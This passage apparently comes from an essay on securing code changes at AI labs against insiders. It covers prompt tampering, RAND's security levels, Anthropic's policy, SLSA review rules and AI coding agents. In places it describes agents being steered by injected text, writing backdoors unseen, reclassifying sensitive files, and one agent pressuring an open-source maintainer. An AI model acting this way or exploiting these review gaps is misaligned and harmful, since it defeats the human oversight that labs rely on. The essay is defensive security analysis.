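A prompt is text that a program can load when it starts or while it runs. An image signature does not cover text stored outside the image, so somebody could change how Grok behaves by editing its prompt, and the cluster would still verify the software correctly. Google's rule that settings must go through the same review as code would apply to a prompt supplied with the job. If the program fetches the prompt later, it should verify a signature on the text and require evidence that a second person approved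 it.

The xAI case also shows why a review policy should not depend on employees following it, since xAI had a review process and somebody bypassed it. RAND likewise says that nobody should be able to avoid the second approval for sensitive code by using a "force submit" button or accessing the files directly.

### What RAND and Anthropic ask for

RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, each designed to resist more capable attackers. The requirements for people who write code become specific at SL3:

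- At least two people approve every update to sensitive code, including any code through which people access the weights.
- Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes a significant delay.
- Code that accesses the weights is simple and uses as little outside code as possible.
- Outside testers receive employee credentials, so that they can try what an insider would try.

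SL4 adds a waiting period (for example, 24 hours) between proposing and accepting a change to the code that handles access to weights. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives other people time to see the change and object. It would help less against a bugdoor, which could go unnoticed for much longer than a day.

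SL4 also requires SLSA Level 3 for all software. RAND warned that this level concerned the build process and did not rule out source tampering or malicious code from the supplier. SLSA has since added the Source Track, so a lab following the recommendation today should specify a source level as well as a build level.

RAND also asks labs to screen people with access to weights every six months and to train staff to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it doesn't show how reliable the signs are, since plenty of honest employees sometimes behave oddly too.

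The RAND report is about theft and treats protecting a model from manipulation as outside its scope. Code that selects training data may never touch the weights directly, yet an insider could use it to change how a model behaves. A lab that wants to prevent sabotage has to extend the two-person rule to that code and to the code that tests models.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes five security levels. Source code contains some of this knowledge, so a lab should also limit which repositories an engineer can read. This partly conflicts with code review, because engineers cannot check code they cannot read.

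Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its strictest industry recommendation on insiders applies once AI can fully replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. A developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation covers everyone up to the chief executive and includes unauthorised changes to models.

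Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. Its own plan for that stage includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles.

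RAND's rules are easier to check than Anthropic's recommendation. An auditor can count the approvals on a commit or measure how long it waited, whereas people may disagree about whether an argument is strong. But Anthropic's recommendation covers sabotage, which RAND's report leaves out. It also applies to people who might order others to approve a change, which matters because a two-person rule is weak if one of the two is the other's boss.

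Logs are mostly useful after an attack, though they may help stop one that needs several steps. They also need to be protected from the people whose actions they record. For SL4, RAND recommends sending logs over one-way hardware links to a separate network, so that an insider with administrator rights cannot edit them.

Labs have so far promised less than these recommendations call for. Anthropic does not yet aim to stop insiders with continuing access to the systems that process weights. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to stored weights, but this does not control who can change the code that uses them.

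### AI agents as committers

AI models now write many commits. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on a later Anthropic risk report, also states that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases.

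If an engineer at the hypothetical lab has an AI agent write a change through the engineer's account, the repository records the engineer as the author. If a backdoor later turns up, investigators can't tell from this record whether the engineer wrote it, asked the agent for it, or never read the agent's code.

If the agent has its own account, the record is more accurate about who wrote the code but may not show who gave the instructions. The lab should record both the agent and whoever instructed it, along with the model version and the text of the task. SLSA lets each platform decide what its detailed source records contain, so adding these items does not violate the specification.

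SLSA's rule for two-person review counts only humans. If an engineer uploads code that an agent wrote, one other person has to review it, though the engineer may have uploaded it without reading it. If the agent uploads the code under its own account, two people have to review it, and one of them can be the engineer who assigned the task. Giving agents separate accounts therefore improves review as well as the records.

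An organisation can permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to outside packages, and bots that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must have an identity and a codebase that no one person can influence. Read literally, this definition might cover a coding agent, because giving the agent a task does not change its code. But one engineer's instructions can completely change what the agent writes, which defeats the purpose of the definition. Labs should not give coding agents this exemption.

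For the same reason, an agent's approval should not replace a person's. An engineer who can tell one agent to write a change and another to approve it effectively controls two accounts. Using different models for the two agents would reduce the chance that both overlook the same innocent mistake, but it would not stop an engineer who can instruct both.

An outsider may also influence an agent through text it reads, such as a web page or package documentation. The commit would then come from an authorised account inside the lab, even though no employee had done anything wrong. The agent could also cause harm without instructions from anyone. For AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, Anthropic recommends restricting their access, reviewing their code and monitoring their behaviour.

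The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had pressured an open-source maintainer, so reviewers may have to withstand persistent requests from AI agents as well as people.

The number of changes may be the hardest problem. Suppose a lab has 200 engineers and merges 1,000 changes a day, each of which takes a reviewer 15 minutes. Review then takes each engineer an hour and a quarter a day. If agents increase the number to 4,000, review takes five hours. Most engineers would probably start approving code without reading it properly, and the source attestations would look the same as before.

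The lab could reserve careful review for code that can reach weights, select training data, test models, define builds or change admission policies. If such code accounts for 5% of the 4,000 changes, and two people spend half an hour on each, review takes each engineer one hour a day. Agents could review the other changes, with people checking a sample, as long as the cluster gives images built from them no access to weights or release tests.

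Agents should also not be allowed to approve changes to the list that defines this 5%. Otherwise an engineer could have an agent reclassify a sensitive file as ordinary code and then change the file without human review.
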